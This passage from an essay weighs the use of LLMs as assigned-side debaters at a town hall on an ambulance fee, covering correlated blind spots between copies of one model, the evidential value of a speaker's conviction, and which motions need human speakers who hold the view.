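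This kept the two sides apart, but it also made the false side defend a larger falsehood, which judges may have found easier to reject. On policy questions, drift can be useful. If both LLMs end up supporting an ambulance fee with an exemption for poorer residents, the council has learned about a compromise. An organiser who wants a contest could have each debater commit to three statements beforehand, publish the statements, and let the moderator step in when a debater abandons one. Any compromise could then come up after the vote.

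### Two copies of one model

When both debaters are copies of one model, they share their knowledge, leanings and blind spots. They differ only in their instructions and in what each has said so far. If each copy misses a relevant consideration with probability m, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

chance that both miss it = m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

If 50 considerations bear on the ambulance fee and each debater misses 10 of them, m is 20%. Two unrelated debaters would both miss about 2 of the 50. With a correlation of 0.6, they would both miss about 7, and with a correlation of 1, they would both miss all 10. Nobody has measured ρ for opposing debaters. It is probably below 1 even for copies, because a debater told to oppose the fee will look for considerations that its opponent has no reason to look for.

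Copies of the same model have the advantage of being evenly matched. In the 2025 study, o3 won more than 70% of its debates against the other three models, so ability could easily decide a debate between o3 and a weaker model. An organiser who wants different models could split the audience randomly in half and run the debate once for each half, with the models swapping sides. If the same model gained votes in both halves, its skill probably mattered more than its side.

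The opposed rewards in the 2018 proposal give copies of a model a reason to expose each other's mistakes, but a copy can't expose a mistake it is unable to find. Debaters also get no reward for raising a consideration that helps neither side, even if residents need to know it. For example, if ambulances are slow mainly because they queue outside the hospital, and the fee wouldn't change that, both debaters might leave it out.

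In many experiments, the debaters don't have opposed rewards. Carro and colleagues didn't train the debaters in their 2025 or 2026 experiments, so neither side was rewarded for winning. The debaters argued opposing sides because they were instructed to, as commercial models would at a town hall.

Two copies of the same model can still have a real contest when they are assigned opposite sides. When a chess program plays itself, each side has to answer the other's threats, and a spectator can learn from the game. Opposition in a debate is likewise real to the extent that each speaker attacks what the other has actually claimed. But the copies disagree because the organiser asked them to, so their disagreement isn't evidence that the question is hard, as it would be if two people had studied it independently and come to different conclusions.

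### What conviction supplies

The fact that someone holds a view can be evidence in itself. In terms of odds,

odds after hearing her view = odds before × (chance she opposes the fee if it is harmful / chance she opposes it if it is harmless).

If a paramedic would oppose a harmful fee 80% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time, her opposition doubles the odds that the fee is harmful. A listener who began at 50% should move to 67% before hearing her reasons. An LLM that the organiser has told to oppose the fee will do so whether or not it is harmful, so its opposition alone shouldn't change the listener's estimate. The same is true of a lawyer or of a student who drew that side. These debaters can inform the audience only through the reasons they give, which the audience can judge on their merits.

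Besides this evidence, conviction supplies several things that an organiser can replace to different degrees:

| What a sincere speaker brings | What can replace it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to find the best case | Instructions, training and a capable opponent | Probably little |
| Accountability for false claims | A named person who checks the speech and corrects errors publicly | The speaker's own fear of being caught |
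| Testimony from experience | Quotations from paramedics and patients | The chance to question the witness |
| A personal stake in the result | Nothing | Knowledge of what the decision means to someone who has to live with it |

Conviction also has drawbacks that Mill's ideal speaker seems to avoid. A paramedic may oppose the fee because it threatens her job, and a person with a strong view may leave out whatever weakens it. An LLM can present a side without anger or fear of losing face. But its leanings and its maker's interests can still distort what it says, as the panel on the AI industry showed, and these are harder for an audience to see than a paramedic's stake in her job.

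### Which motions need believers

Little is lost when debaters have no opinions if the motion depends mainly on records that anyone can check. If the question is whether fees reduced needless calls in other cities, a speaker's sincerity adds little to the figures. Most factual questions in the debate experiments were of this kind.

The drawback of using LLMs as debaters is larger when important evidence exists only in people's experience. Records include the calls that residents made, but not the resident who sat with chest pains for an hour instead of calling because of the cost. An LLM can say that such people exist, but only someone who has done this can answer a neighbour who asks what she was thinking. For the ambulance motion, an organiser could have the LLMs argue about the records for 20 minutes and then give the floor to a paramedic and two residents, one on each side.

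The loss of debaters who believe what they argue is greatest on questions such as assisted dying or whether a town should remove a monument. People on both sides have built part of their lives around the answer, and others often need to understand what it means to those people before they can judge fairly. Mill wanted arguments to be heard from people who believed them, and he had religion and morals particularly in mind. Two LLMs could set out the arguments on assisted dying more completely than most speakers, but residents might reasonably resent hearing a machine speak for the dying when a patient was willing to speak.

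An LLM is most useful when nobody is willing to argue one side. In a small town where every councillor supports the fee and the ambulance crews work for the council, a resident who opposes it in public may lose friends or a job. From 1587, the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints because few people close to the case wanted to. After it abolished the traditional post in 1983, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, a sincere critic, to argue against Mother Teresa, according to Spirituality & Health. A town could likewise start by inviting opponents to speak, and assign their side to an LLM only if none came forward.
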